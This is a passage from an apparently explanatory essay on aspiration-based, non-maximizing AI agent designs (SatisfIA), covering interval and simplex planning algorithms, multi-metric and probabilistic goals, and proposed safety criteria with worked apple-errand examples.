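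Dima and colleagues also propose computing the intervals with two more moderate reference policies in place of the maximizing and minimizing ones. An agent whose aspiration reaches the end of an interval then follows a moderate policy instead of an extreme one. They prove that the guarantee still holds as long as the aspiration overlaps the range between the two reference policies. The agent may have to turn down feasible targets outside that narrower range. Somebody also has to supply the moderate policies and know that they are moderate in the ways that matter.

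A household could also ask for more than an average. In one of the designers' examples, it wants 26 apples in expectation, with a standard deviation of at most 3 and no more than about a 5% chance of having fewer than ten. The same request requires the 5% quantile of the number of surviving humans to be at least 8 billion. The basic algorithm can't handle such a request.

### Evidence from agents with limits on average cost

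Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have more practical experience with goals stated as averages. Their agents usually maximize a reward while keeping the expected cost of an episode (one run of the task) below a limit. *SteinGate* (2026) points out that such an agent can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25, in which an agent has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

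Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same limit. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents exceeded the limit even on average across all episodes, so the use of averages can't explain their bad episodes. The clearest case is an algorithm called CPO, whose cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also performed the task badly, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

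Tighter limits and penalties aimed at the worst episodes failed in the navigation tasks with many hazards, because the agents stopped doing anything useful before their worst episodes became acceptable. In two simulated locomotion tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works where an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A similar restriction probably applies to aspirations, because requiring a small spread helps only if the environment allows some consistent way to meet the target.

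An agent can even knowingly break its limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must keep its expected wheel damage in a cave at 5 or less. In a simplified version, the rover heads for a high-reward tunnel. Half the time, its sensors then suggest that the tunnel is rocky, and the expected damage of continuing rises to 8. Otherwise, it falls to 2. Under the optimal policy, the rover continues in both cases because the average is still 5, even though it could stay within the limit by switching to another tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

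Their remedy is to apply the limit again at every later step, so that the damage so far plus the expected future damage never exceeds 5, whatever the rover has observed. The SatisfIA algorithm has no such rule. It updates the aspiration so that a high result in one case can offset a low result in another, as when the robot aims for 3.75 apples after a successful bus trip. If the remedy were applied strictly to a single target value, it would rule out the bus, because a late bus always means no apples. The remedy works better with an interval wide enough to include the results of ordinary bad luck.

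The rover goes over the rocks because it gets more reward that way. An aspiration-based agent has no reward to gain from a gamble, so although the theorem allows it to gamble, it has no reason to prefer doing so.

An aspiration also keeps track of past results, which can make outcomes vary much less. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage. If expected damage is limited to 5 units, the optimal policy in the paper's comparison continues with probability 5/6 each time. The damage then varies widely, and about one episode in six has 10 units or more. An agent that must never exceed 5 units always stops at 5. The SatisfIA planner, with an aspiration of 5 units and enough time, would also stop at exactly 5, because its aspiration falls by one with each repetition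 until it reaches 0. Although its goal is only an average, it can get the same result every time if the environment involves no chance.

### From a value to an interval

The designers worry that hitting an exact value requires unusually precise policies, which might be dangerous because they are so special. In the errand, three numbers describe a policy without memory: the probabilities of walking, of taking the bus, and of buying two packs at the market. Only one point in this three-dimensional space gives the most apples on average. The policies that average exactly 2.5 apples form a surface, which has no volume. Those that average between 2 and 3 form a solid region, so a small change to a policy inside it still meets the goal.

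The interval algorithm follows the same steps as the original one. For each action, the agent takes the interval closest to its aspiration that fits inside the action's feasibility set, without making it wider than the aspiration. It then picks an under-achieving and an over-achieving action by comparing midpoints. If m stands for the midpoint of the state's aspiration and m⁻ and m⁺ for those of the two actions, the probability of the over-achieving action is

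p = (m − m⁻)/(m⁺ − m⁻).

The published formula has a misprint here. Its last term repeats the under-achieving action where the over-achieving one should be. After acting, the agent rescales both ends of the interval the same way it rescaled the single value.

With an aspiration of [2, 3], walking gets the interval [3, 4] and staying in gets the single value 0. The midpoints are 3.5 and 0, so the robot walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7 to match the aspiration's midpoint of 2.5. The expected Total is then between 5/7 × 3 ≈ 2.14 and 5/7 × 4 ≈ 2.86, which is inside the aspiration. This holds in general, because a mixture of intervals no wider than the aspiration is itself no wider, and it lies inside the aspiration if it has the same midpoint. The induction then works as before, provided the initial aspiration lies entirely within the feasible range.

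Although the initial interval allows some leeway, the expected Total is always exactly its midpoint. This follows by the same induction, since p matches the midpoints and rescaling preserves them. A robot with the aspiration [2, 3] still brings home 2.5 apples on average, but after walking, it now aims for the middle of [3, 4] instead of the lowest possible value, so it doesn't turn into a minimizer.

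Dima and colleagues use the leeway more fully. Their agent, which can also handle several metrics, picks one action freely and adds only as much of a counteracting action as it needs to keep the mixture inside the aspiration. If the robot picks walking and counteracts with staying in, it can walk with probability 3/4, because 3/4 × 4 = 3 is just within the limit. The agent can also shrink an action's interval first, which gives it more freedom now but less later. If the robot shrinks the interval for walking to [3, 3.5], the probability rises to 6/7. If it shrinks the interval to the single value 3, it can walk for certain, but then it has to buy exactly one pack.

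### When the goal amounts to satisficing

If the upper end of the aspiration is the highest feasible Total, the goal is to get at least a certain amount in expectation, and the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. A goal of succeeding with a probability of at least 95% works the same way if the upper end is the highest probability the agent can achieve. The two algorithms treat such goals differently. If the goal is to get at least four apples, the earlier interval algorithm uses the aspiration [4, 6] and the agent brings home exactly five on average, so it never maximizes in this example, although the goal would allow it to.

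In the version by Dima and colleagues, a satisficer can turn into an agent that has to avoid the maximum. Suppose the household asks for at least two apples, so the aspiration is [2, 6], and the robot takes public transport, which narrows the interval to [2, 4]. If the bus arrives, the robot can still get anything from 3 to 6. The agent keeps its interval's width of 2 instead of stretching it to 3, and centres it on the matching point, 4.5, so its new aspiration is [3.5, 5.5]. A satisficer could always buy two packs after the bus arrives, but this robot can't, because six apples lie outside its aspiration.

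This happens because luck can leave the agent with a wider range of possibilities than it had before. A schedule that forces aspirations to shrink can have the same effect without luck. If the robot must halve the width of its aspiration before walking, [2, 6] becomes [3, 5], which again rules out always buying two packs.

The effect depends on how the agent passes on its aspiration. If it instead stretched the whole interval to fit the new state, it would aim for [3, 6] at the market and could still maximize. Dima and colleagues note that this change would make the agent behave like a quantilizer, which chooses at random among the options above some threshold, and that the change is possible only when there is a single metric.

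## Meeting targets for several quantities at once

An agent with one target for apples and another for money can't run the single-metric algorithm separately for each, because it takes one action at a time and every action may change both quantities. Action probabilities that give the right number of apples on average may give the wrong average amount of money. The 2024 algorithm by Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver therefore treats all the metrics together. The agent has to bring the vector of expected Totals into a target region in a space with one dimension for each metric.

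### Goals as convex sets

In one of their examples, someone asks for ten oranges or apples in total, at no more than one euro each. With o for the oranges bought, a for the apples bought and c for the euros spent, the aspiration is the set of all points with

o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10, where none of the three is negative.

Ten oranges for eight euros would meet the request, and so would five apples and five oranges for ten euros. Separate intervals couldn't express this request, because a range from 0 to 10 for each fruit would also allow no fruit at all, or twenty pieces. The set of acceptable outcomes is sloped, so one more apple makes up for one fewer orange. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives a similar example, a request for at least two apples and one pear at no more than one euro per item, where the spending limit rises with the number of items.

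The set of acceptable expected Totals has to be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies gets an expected Total halfway between theirs. If the set had a gap there, mixing two acceptable policies could give an unacceptable average.

This excludes some ordinary requests, such as "ten oranges or ten apples, but no mixture". A goal for these averages couldn't capture that request anyway, because an agent that always buys five of each has the same expected Total as one that tosses a coin to choose between ten oranges and ten apples.

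The price limit also applies on average. Suppose the agent buys 5 pieces at €1.50 each on half the days and 15 pieces at €0.80 each on the others. It buys an average of 10 pieces for €9.75 a day, which meets the aspiration even though it pays too much per piece on half the days.

### Why exact feasibility sets are hard to handle

With one metric, the feasibility set is an interval, so two numbers describe it. With several metrics, it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a polygon or a polyhedron. A computer could calculate these shapes by working backwards from the final states, as it does with intervals. The set for an action is the probability-weighted average of the next states' sets, each shifted by its Delta. The set for a state is the smallest convex set that contains the sets of all its actions.

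The number of corners can be a problem because, in the worst case, it grows exponentially with the number of states, as Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) proved in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that the number can be large even with two metrics. They constructed decision problems with n states in which the trade-off curve between the probabilities of two events has n^Ω(log n) corners. The exponent grows with n, so the number of corners eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

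Checking whether one target is achievable is much easier than listing all the corners. For goals about the probabilities of events, Etessami and colleagues do this check with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best point under linear constraints. Their algorithm also produces a suitable policy, and it runs in time polynomial in the size of the decision problem. So an efficient way to meet several targets on average existed long before the SatisfIA project. Dima and colleagues add an algorithm that leaves much of the choice of actions open until the agent acts.

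This openness matters because other methods can produce a lottery over several policies, each of which maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics. One example is Su and colleagues' method for deciding when a self-driving car should switch from a neural-network controller to a simpler one. Such a lottery may suit a switch between two controllers, but in a powerful agent it would be the multi-metric version of the all-or-nothing method, which the SatisfIA designers consider catastrophic for safety.

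### Reference policies and their simplices

Dima and colleagues replace the exact feasibility set with a simplex. A simplex is the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions, with d + 1 corners in d dimensions: a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three.

The agent gets these corners from d + 1 reference policies. For each policy, it uses ordinary Bellman equations to compute the expected Totals from every state and after every action. The corners of the reference simplex for a state s are V₁(s), …, V_{d+1}(s), and those for an action a in that state are Q₁(s, a), …, Q_{d+1}(s, a). With a single metric and the minimizing and maximizing policies as references, the simplices are the intervals of the earlier algorithm.

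Every point in a reference simplex is feasible, because the agent could draw one of the reference policies at random, with suitable probabilities, and follow it to the end. The simplex usually leaves out some feasible points, so an agent that relies on it may turn down a target it could have met, but it never accepts one it can't meet. The simplex has to contain at least one acceptable point. If part of the initial aspiration lies outside the simplex, the agent can start with a smaller set that lies inside.

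### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the agent is in state s with aspiration E, and let x be the centre of E, meaning the average of its corners.

1. **Directions.** For each corner V_i(s) of the state's simplex, the agent draws a line from x to the corner and lists the actions whose own simplices touch this line. The list always includes the action that the i-th reference policy takes in s, because that action's simplex has a corner at V_i(s).
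2. **Candidates.** The agent picks one action from each of the d + 1 lists, and one more from all available actions. The last one is the free candidate. The algorithm doesn't prescribe how to pick, so safety criteria can decide.
3. **Action-aspirations.** For each candidate, the agent moves a copy of E until it fits into the candidate's simplex, and shrinks it if necessary. It moves the copy towards the corner V_i(s) for a candidate from the i-th list, and towards the middle of the candidate's own simplex for the free candidate. It keeps the copy as large as possible and then makes the move as short as possible.
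4. **Probabilities.** A linear program finds probabilities for the d + 2 candidates such that the mixture of their action-aspirations lies inside E. Among all such probabilities, it chooses those that make the free candidate as likely as possible.
5. **Action.** The agent draws one candidate with these probabilities, remembers its action-aspiration and acts.

The fourth step could fail if no suitable probabilities existed, but Dima and colleagues prove that they always do. Since x lies inside the state's simplex, the corners surround it, and the pulls towards them cancel out if one weights them correctly. The copy of E for the i-th list has moved by some vector z_i that points from x towards V_i(s). There are therefore probabilities p_i with Σ p_i · z_i = 0. If E_i is the action-aspiration of that candidate, then

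Σ p_i · E_i ⊆ Σ p_i · (E + z_i) = E + Σ p_i · z_i = E.

The first equality holds because E is convex. This solution gives the free candidate zero probability, so the agent may have to drop its preferred action, but it always has an action it can take.

With two metrics, the agent may need to mix three actions to hit a target exactly, whereas with a single metric two are enough, one that overshoots the target and one that undershoots it.

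### An errand with apples and euros

In this example, which isn't from the paper, a robot at a market should buy three apples and spend €3, both in expectation. It can buy nothing, six ordinary apples for €3, or six organic apples for €9. Written as (apples, euros), these options are the points (0, 0), (6, 3) and (6, 9), which form a triangle around the target (3, 3).

To average three apples, the robot has to buy six of them half the time. To average three euros, it has to split that half equally between the two kinds:

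1/2 · (0, 0) + 1/4 · (6, 3) + 1/4 · (6, 9) = (3, 3).

These are the only weights that work, so it doesn't matter which option the robot picks as its free candidate. The average meets the target exactly, but no single outcome is (3, 3). The robot comes home with nothing on half the days, and on a quarter of all days it spends three times its target average.

Now suppose a stall also sells bags of three apples for €3. If the robot picks the bag as its free candidate, the linear program gives the bag a probability of 1, and the robot gets (3, 3) every time. But if the robot picks the organic apples as its free candidate and the three corner options as the others, it runs the same lottery as before. Both policies satisfy the theorem, so the quality of the result depends on how the robot picks its candidates.

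A free candidate can also be near the target without meeting it. If each bag holds four apples and costs €4, the robot can buy one bag with probability 3/4 and nothing with probability 1/4, which again gives (3, 3) in expectation.

Leeway gives the free candidate more weight. Suppose the household accepts an average that is off by up to one apple and one euro, so the aspiration is a square covering 2 to 4 apples and 2 to 4 euros, and the robot only has its original three options. If it picks the ordinary apples as its free candidate, their probability rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and it buys nothing the rest of the time. The expected Total is then (4, 2), which is a corner of the square. The linear program uses up the leeway to make the free candidate more likely, so the average can easily end up at the edge of what the household accepts.

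### Carrying the aspiration to the next state

After acting, the agent observes the next state and sets a new aspiration. It first writes the centre of its action-aspiration as a weighted average of the corners of the action's simplex. It then applies the same weights to the corners of the new state's simplex, centres a copy of the action-aspiration on the resulting point, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit.

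Now suppose the robot tries to reach the market on a bus that costs €1 and gets there with probability 1/2. Otherwise the robot has to use a kiosk, where it can buy nothing, two ordinary apples for €1 or two organic apples for €5. The three reference policies are to buy nothing, ordinary apples or organic apples wherever the robot ends up. For the bus, they give corners at (0, 1), (4, 3) and (4, 8).

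If the action-aspiration for the bus has its centre at (2, 3.25), the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The same weights give a centre of (3, 3) at the market and (1, 1.5) at the kiosk. Averaged over both cases and with the fare added, the result is

1/2 · (3, 3) + 1/2 · (1, 1.5) + (0, 1) = (2, 3.25).

The Bellman equations make each corner of the action's simplex equal to the average of the Delta plus the corresponding corner in the next state. The same is true of any fixed weighted average of the corners, so the target is met on average. The single-metric algorithm rescales in the same way, but with two ends instead of d + 1 corners.

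The new aspirations also have the same shape as the old one and are no larger, so their average, with the Deltas added, lies inside the action-aspiration. The fourth step ensures that the mixture of action-aspirations lies inside the state's aspiration. The proof then works backwards from the final states, as it does for one metric and under the same conditions.

The agent gradually loses leeway. Suppose the aspiration for the bus allows 0.4 apples and 40 cents either way. A square of this size fits into the market's triangle, but at the kiosk it has to shrink to about 0.29 apples and 29 cents either way.

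*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposed in April 2024 to map the whole set from one simplex to the other instead of just its centre, which could keep more leeway. With two or more metrics, however, the map can skew the set. Suppose two next states are equally likely, the Deltas are zero and the action-aspiration is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. The map might skew the square in one state so that it includes (3, 1), and skew it the opposite way in the other state so that it includes (3, −1). An agent that aimed for these two points would get (3, 0) on average, far outside the original square.

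A supplement to the paper describes another way to keep more leeway, by cutting off the parts of the set that stick out of a simplex instead of shrinking the whole set. But each cut can add as many as d + 1 new sides, so the number of corners may become very large. Dima and colleagues expect this variant to be slower, though they haven't analysed it formally.

An agent can also shrink its aspiration set on purpose to allow the free candidate a higher probability. The suggested schedule multiplies the set's volume by at most 1 − 1/T when T steps remain. Over ten steps, the largest allowed factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on, so the set loses a tenth of its original volume at each step and ends as a single point.

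The supplement includes a video of one run with this schedule. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid for ten steps, and two metrics change by random amounts that depend on its square. In this run the final point was still inside the initial aspiration, so the agent met its goal in that episode, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Heitzig's institute has published *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024), a Python implementation of such agents.

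### The cost of computing a decision

Dima and colleagues prove that the running time of their algorithm is linear in the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, once the agent has its reference policies. If the aspiration is itself a simplex, choosing one action takes a time of order

d⁴ · |A| · L,

where |A| is the number of available actions and L measures the numerical precision of the input. Doubling the number of metrics multiplies this bound by 16, while doubling the number of actions only doubles it.

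For other shapes, the bound depends on the number of sides k_c and the number of corners k_v:

(k_v^1.5 · d^2.5 · |A| + (k_v · k_c)^1.5 · d) · L.

This matters for the most natural kind of goal, a separate range for each metric. With d metrics, these ranges form a box with only 2d sides but 2^d corners (1,024 for ten metrics and more than a million for twenty), so the bound is no longer polynomial in d. The problem is probably avoidable, since a program can check whether a box fits into a simplex without listing the box's corners, but the published bound doesn't reflect this.

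### Finding the reference policies

There is no such bound for the search for reference policies. The agent needs d + 1 policies whose expected Totals surround some feasible and acceptable point x. The search starts with x and a random direction. Working backwards from the final states, it constructs a policy whose expected Total lies roughly in that direction from x. The next search direction is the average of the directions from the expected Totals found so far to x, because the search still needs a policy on the other side of x. Once there are at least d + 1 expected Totals, a linear program tests whether they surround x.

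In the earlier sketch, each reference policy maximized a weighted combination of the metrics. The newer search compares only the angles between directions and ignores how far a policy goes. The reference policies therefore needn't be extreme, but nothing ensures that they are moderate.

Using angles has two drawbacks. Expected values add up from step to step but angles don't, so choosing the best angle at each step may not give the best angle overall. Angles also depend on the units, so the search may find different policies if the robot counts cents instead of euros. The other parts of the algorithm give the same results in any units, except for some safety criteria such as the variance of the Total.

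Dima and colleagues could not prove any limit on the number of policies the search has to try. They compare it with a simple case in which the results lie in independent and uniformly random directions from x, where the search would need 2d + 1 policies on average. With one metric (d = 1), this is like tossing a coin until both sides have come up, which takes three tosses on average.

They then tested the search on random decision problems with ten steps, two actions in each state, two possible next states after each action, and Deltas drawn at random between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. The average number of policies was always below 2d + 1, and they conjecture that it grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random problems too.

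They regard problems with only two actions as a kind of worst case, because the search then often misses the direction it aims for. The test was easy in another respect, because the target was in the middle of what was feasible. It was 5 in every metric, and ten steps with an average Delta of 0.5 add up to 5. A target near the edge should be harder to surround, because most policies then lie on the same side of it. The experiments don't cover such targets, though people may well want them, for example when they ask for low costs and good results at the same time.

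Su and colleagues present a related search method with a proof. Their goal is a box that sets a range for each metric, and they look for the reachable point in the box with the lowest value of a convex loss function. Each round maximizes one weighted sum of the metrics, which gives a reachable point and an upper limit on that sum for any policy. The points found so far form an inner approximation of the feasibility set, and the limits form an outer one. If the outer approximation doesn't touch the box, the goal is infeasible. Otherwise, the gap between the two approximations determines the next weights.

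The search provably always ends, reports a goal as infeasible exactly when it is, and returns a point that is optimal to within a chosen error. The proof doesn't bound the number of rounds the search takes. An aspiration-based agent could perhaps use this search to find its reference policies, but each of those policies would then maximize some weighted sum, which the designers would rather avoid.

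### Goals stated as probabilities

The tea-making butler's 95% success rate was a target for a metric that equals 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. With several such metrics, people can require each wanted event to have a probability of at least α and each unwanted event a probability of at most β. For k wanted and d − k unwanted events, the aspiration set is the box [α, 1]^k × [0, β]^(d−k). The events may overlap or depend on one another, as long as the combination of targets is feasible.

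Etessami and colleagues give a small example with two events and three actions. The first action brings about event A with probability 0.6 and never B. The second brings about B with probability 0.8 and never A. The third gives each event a probability of 0.5. Suppose people want A with a probability of at least 0.55 and B with at least 0.2. The agent can take the third action with probability 0.4 and the first with probability 0.6, which gives A a probability of 0.56 and B a probability of 0.2. If people want at least 0.55 for both, no mixture of the actions is enough, because the two probabilities never add up to more than 1.

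Events also make it possible to control the spread of results. Su and colleagues use them for percentiles. To limit how often a car gets dangerously close to a collision, they count the cases where the time to collision is below a threshold. With several thresholds, one can approximate the whole distribution.

This method can handle the household's request for a limited spread, which the basic algorithm could not. The first metric is the final stock of apples, which should be 26 on average. The second is the squared distance of the final stock from 26. Its expected value should be at most 9, which keeps the standard deviation at or below 3. The third is 1 if the household ends up with fewer than ten apples and 0 otherwise, and its expected value should be at most 0.05. The state has to include the stock, and the request has to be feasible, which it may not be when apples come in packs of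 three.

So the restriction to averages is less severe than it first seems, if someone identifies the right events. Each additional event requires another metric and another reference policy. Dima and colleagues suggest that such goals could eventually contribute to "provably safe" AI, though a proof of this kind would cover only the listed events.

### Drawing the set

The algorithm brings the expected Totals into whatever set people give it, so people can still specify the goal badly by choosing a bad set. Choosing a set is easier than writing down a utility function, because people only have to decide which average results are acceptable instead of ranking all possible worlds. That still requires several judgements, and the algorithm can't check any of them.

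People first have to choose the metrics. The climate request on SatisfIA's website covers global temperature and economic output but not rainfall or food supply, so an agent could meet it while disrupting rainfall and food supply, unless its safety criteria happened to prevent this. Adding metrics for these two would close those gaps, but not the ones that nobody has noticed.

Someone also has to choose the shape of the acceptable set. Separate ranges for each quantity are easy to write down, but they allow every combination, including the worst one. The AI butler in the project's call for collaborators could bring the smallest permitted cup of tea at the lowest permitted temperature, after the full ten minutes and for the full dollar. To exclude this combination, someone has to decide how many degrees a minute's delay is worth. Utility functions are hard to write in large part because they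 require trade-offs like this. The trade-offs are less of a burden here because they have to be right only near the edge of the set, whereas a maximizer relies on them everywhere.

The edge of the target set matters because the agent's average may well land there. For example, the robot with some leeway averaged (4, 2), a corner of its square. If people set a limit of two degrees of warming because anything more would be intolerable, the average may still be two degrees, with some outcomes above it. A tighter set gives more protection, but it may be infeasible, and then somebody has to decide which requirement to relax.

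Probabilities can be just as misleading. Stated as an event, the household's condition about human survival is that the probability of fewer than 8 billion survivors must not exceed 5%. An agent could meet this condition with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The limit could easily be lowered to one in a billion, but the guarantee would then depend on a world model that predicts such tiny probabilities correctly.

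## Choosing the safer way to meet the target

Both planning algorithms guarantee that the agent meets its target on average, but they let it choose which candidate actions to mix. The project's claim to safety depends on this freedom. Few policies maximize an objective, but there are usually many that meet a target, so the agent can look for a cautious one. The SatisfIA designers have proposed several criteria for recognizing cautious actions. The mathematics of these criteria is fairly well developed, but there is very little evidence that they prevent harm.

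### How much freedom a target leaves

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the project's 2024 summary of its work, explains the claim geometrically. A policy without memory assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the possible policies form a region in a space with many dimensions. With 1,000 states and five actions, there are 4,000 dimensions, because the fifth probability in each state follows from the other four. Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, maximizes an objective. But as in the errand example, requiring an exact target removes only one dimension, and allowing an interval removes none.

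Counting dimensions exaggerates the contrast between maximizing and meeting a target. Suppose the world is deterministic and the best policy passes through ten of the 1,000 states. The policy can prescribe anything in the other 990, because the agent never reaches them. The set of maximizing policies therefore has 3,960 dimensions, compared with 3,999 for the set of policies that hit an exact target. The contrast is clearer in the agents' behavior, since the maximizer follows a single path and the aspiration-based agent can choose among many.

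A bigger gap in the argument is that many policies in a large set may be dangerous. The policy that randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect meets its target, and so do countless slight variations of it. The size of the set shows only that the agent has many policies to search for a safer one.

Safety researchers already use similar criteria with maximizers, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an action looks risky. The agent then trades safety against the task, and a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. An aspiration-based agent avoids this trade-off because it is guaranteed to meet its target in expectation whichever suitable candidates it picks, so it can pick the safer ones.

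The target takes precedence over safety, so the safety criteria can't make the agent give up the task. The agent must choose its candidates from actions that together can meet the target. If the only action expected to exceed the target is dangerous, the agent still takes it with whatever probability is needed to meet the target in expectation.

### Judging an action by its next step

The simplest criteria use numbers the agent has already computed. One of them concerns how well the agent performs its task. The squared deviation of aspiration is

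SDA(s, a) = [e(s, a) − e(s)]² / [V_max(s) − V_min(s)]²,

and it measures how far the action would pull the agent away from its present aspiration. The designers want it to reduce the spread of the Total. If the agent mixes an under-achieving and an over-achieving action, the variance of the Total is at least

(1 − p) · [e(s, a⁻) − e(s)]² + p · [e(s, a⁺) − e(s)]²,

so action-aspirations close to e(s) allow a smaller variance. For several metrics, Dima and colleagues suggest comparing the whole aspiration sets by their Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set.

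In the errand with a target of 2.5 apples, the squared deviation is 0 for taking the bus, 0.007 for walking and 0.17 for staying in. A robot that minimized it would always take the bus, even though the bus route has a standard deviation of 2.1 apples, compared with 1.1 for mixing walking and staying in. This happens because the squared deviation only measures the spread from the robot's own random choice and leaves out the chance that the bus is late.

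Two other criteria are supposed to detect extreme behaviour. The squared extremity of aspiration is

SEA(s, a) = 4 · (λ − 1/2)²,

where λ is the relative position of the action-aspiration in the action's feasibility interval. It is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. A value of 1 is a useful warning that the action would turn the agent into a minimizer or maximizer. Walking has this value in the errand, while public transport has a value of 1/4.

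The squared extremity of Delta, SED(s, a), has the same form but replaces λ with the relative position of the action's expected Delta between the lowest and highest expected Deltas among the actions available in that state. It is low for actions whose expected change to the metric in the present step is near the middle of that range.

### Fourteen apples in a week

The designers tried these two criteria on the agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Collecting two a day would meet the target.

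Suppose the agent always minimizes the extremity of its aspiration. If it harvests a apples on the first day, the feasibility interval runs from a − 36 to a + 36, and its middle is a. The aspiration is 14 for every action, so the middle is closest to it if the agent harvests six. On the second day the agent still needs eight apples, and it harvests six again for the same reason. It harvests the last two on the third day and then rests. The criterion is meant to favour moderation, but it makes the agent start with the most extreme harvest available, because that brings the remaining aspiration closer to the middle of the feasibility interval.

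If the agent instead minimizes the extremity of its Delta, it does nothing for the first four days, because doing nothing is midway between eating six apples and harvesting six. It can still catch up after four idle days, but a fifth would leave it with at most 12 apples, too few to meet its target. It therefore harvests two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two days.

The designers then added the two criteria together and reported that the agent would still harvest six apples on the first day. However, their calculation compares (14 − a)² + a² for different harvests and so leaves out the scaling in their own definitions. With the scaling, the sum on the first day is

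(14 − a)²/1,296 + a²/36,

and the second term dominates. The agent then starts with an idle day and never harvests six apples, although it leaves nine of the 14 for the last two days.

| What the agent minimizes | Apples per day |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, without the scaling | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple |
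| Sum of both, as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |
| Extremity of Delta, added up over the week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The designers blame the failures on the one-step criteria, which don't anticipate later actions. The last row of the table, which is not in their post, supports this. An agent that minimizes the extremity of its Deltas over the whole week has to minimize the sum of the squared harvests, which for a fixed total means making the harvests equal. The same measure that led to four idle days therefore produces the steady schedule when the agent looks ahead.

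### Criteria that look further ahead

The farsighted counterpart of the squared deviation is the variance of the Total itself. Let δ be the change in this step and R everything the agent gains later. The square of their sum is δ² + 2δR + R², so the agent can compute the expected square M of its Total step by step:

M(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [δ² + 2δ · V(s′) + M(s′)]

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)².

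V and Q are now the expected Totals under the agent's own policy, and M(s′) is the average of M over the actions it would take in s′. For the bus with a target of 2.5, M is 2/3 × (3/4 × 3² + 1/4 × 6²) = 10.5. Subtracting 2.5² gives a variance of 4.25, which corresponds to the standard deviation of about 2.1. Walking and staying in each have a variance of 0, and mixing them adds only 1.25, so the mixture is steadier than the bus by this criterion.

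The agent has to know its later choices before it makes the present one, but the algorithm for several metrics never computes a full policy, because it first draws its candidates and then works out their probabilities. Dima and colleagues give a second version that does compute one. Trying every combination of candidates could take |A|^(d+2) linear programs, or 10,000 for ten actions and two metrics, so this version instead averages the action-aspirations within each list and solves a single linear program.

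That lets the agent make one decision with little computation, but it also has to go through its later decisions, which depend on its aspiration as well as on the state. If every path to a state brings a different aspiration, the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of steps. The same applies to another farsighted criterion, terminal state distance, which measures how much the agent expects the world to differ between the start and end of the task.

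**Disordering potential** avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the aspiration. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues want to keep the agent out of positions where it could cause a lot of disorder, and they relate this loosely to power-seeking. They measure unpredictability with Shannon entropy, the average of −log P over the possible outcomes, which is larger when many outcomes are about equally likely.

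The potential H is 0 in a final state. For an action, it is the unpredictability of the next state plus the potential that remains there:

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)].

In a state, the most disorderly agent would choose the action probabilities p_a that maximize Σ p_a · [H(s, a) − log p_a]. At the maximum, H(s, a) − log p_a must be the same for all actions, because otherwise shifting some probability from one action to another would increase the sum. Hence p_a is proportional to exp H(s, a), and inserting this gives

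H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a), summed over all actions a.

Mathematicians call this form log-sum-exp. Here, exp H is the effective number of different futures the agent could bring about, and these numbers add up over the actions. In the errand, staying in has one future, walking has two because the robot can buy one pack or two, and public transport has three because the bus may also be late. The robot therefore has six futures from home, so H is log 6, or about 1.8.

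The agent can compute this once for every state without knowing anything about human values. The criterion's main weakness is that it therefore counts futures without regard to how bad they are. A robot that can pick any of 1,000 harmless paint colours has a potential of log 1,000, or about 6.9, while a robot next to a single button that would start a war has a potential of log 2, or about 0.7.

The equations also don't match the definition. Dima and colleagues define the potential as the entropy of the sequence of states, but the term −log p_a adds the unpredictability of the agent's own actions. The two are equal only if the agent's action can be inferred from the next state. Ten buttons with the same effect would raise the computed potential by up to log 10, although the world would be no less predictable.

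The last criterion compares the agent with a default policy π⁰, which it might have learned by watching people do similar tasks. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the shopping model:

D(s, a) = log[p̂ / π⁰(a | s)] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · D(s′).

The agent doesn't yet know how likely it is to take the action, so p̂ is an estimate. With d metrics there are d + 2 candidates, so Dima and colleagues suggest 1/(d + 2). If people walk on 70% of days, take the bus on 25% and stay in on 5%, the first term is about −0.7 for walking, 0.3 for the bus and 1.9 for staying in. The term is infinite for an action that nobody ever takes.

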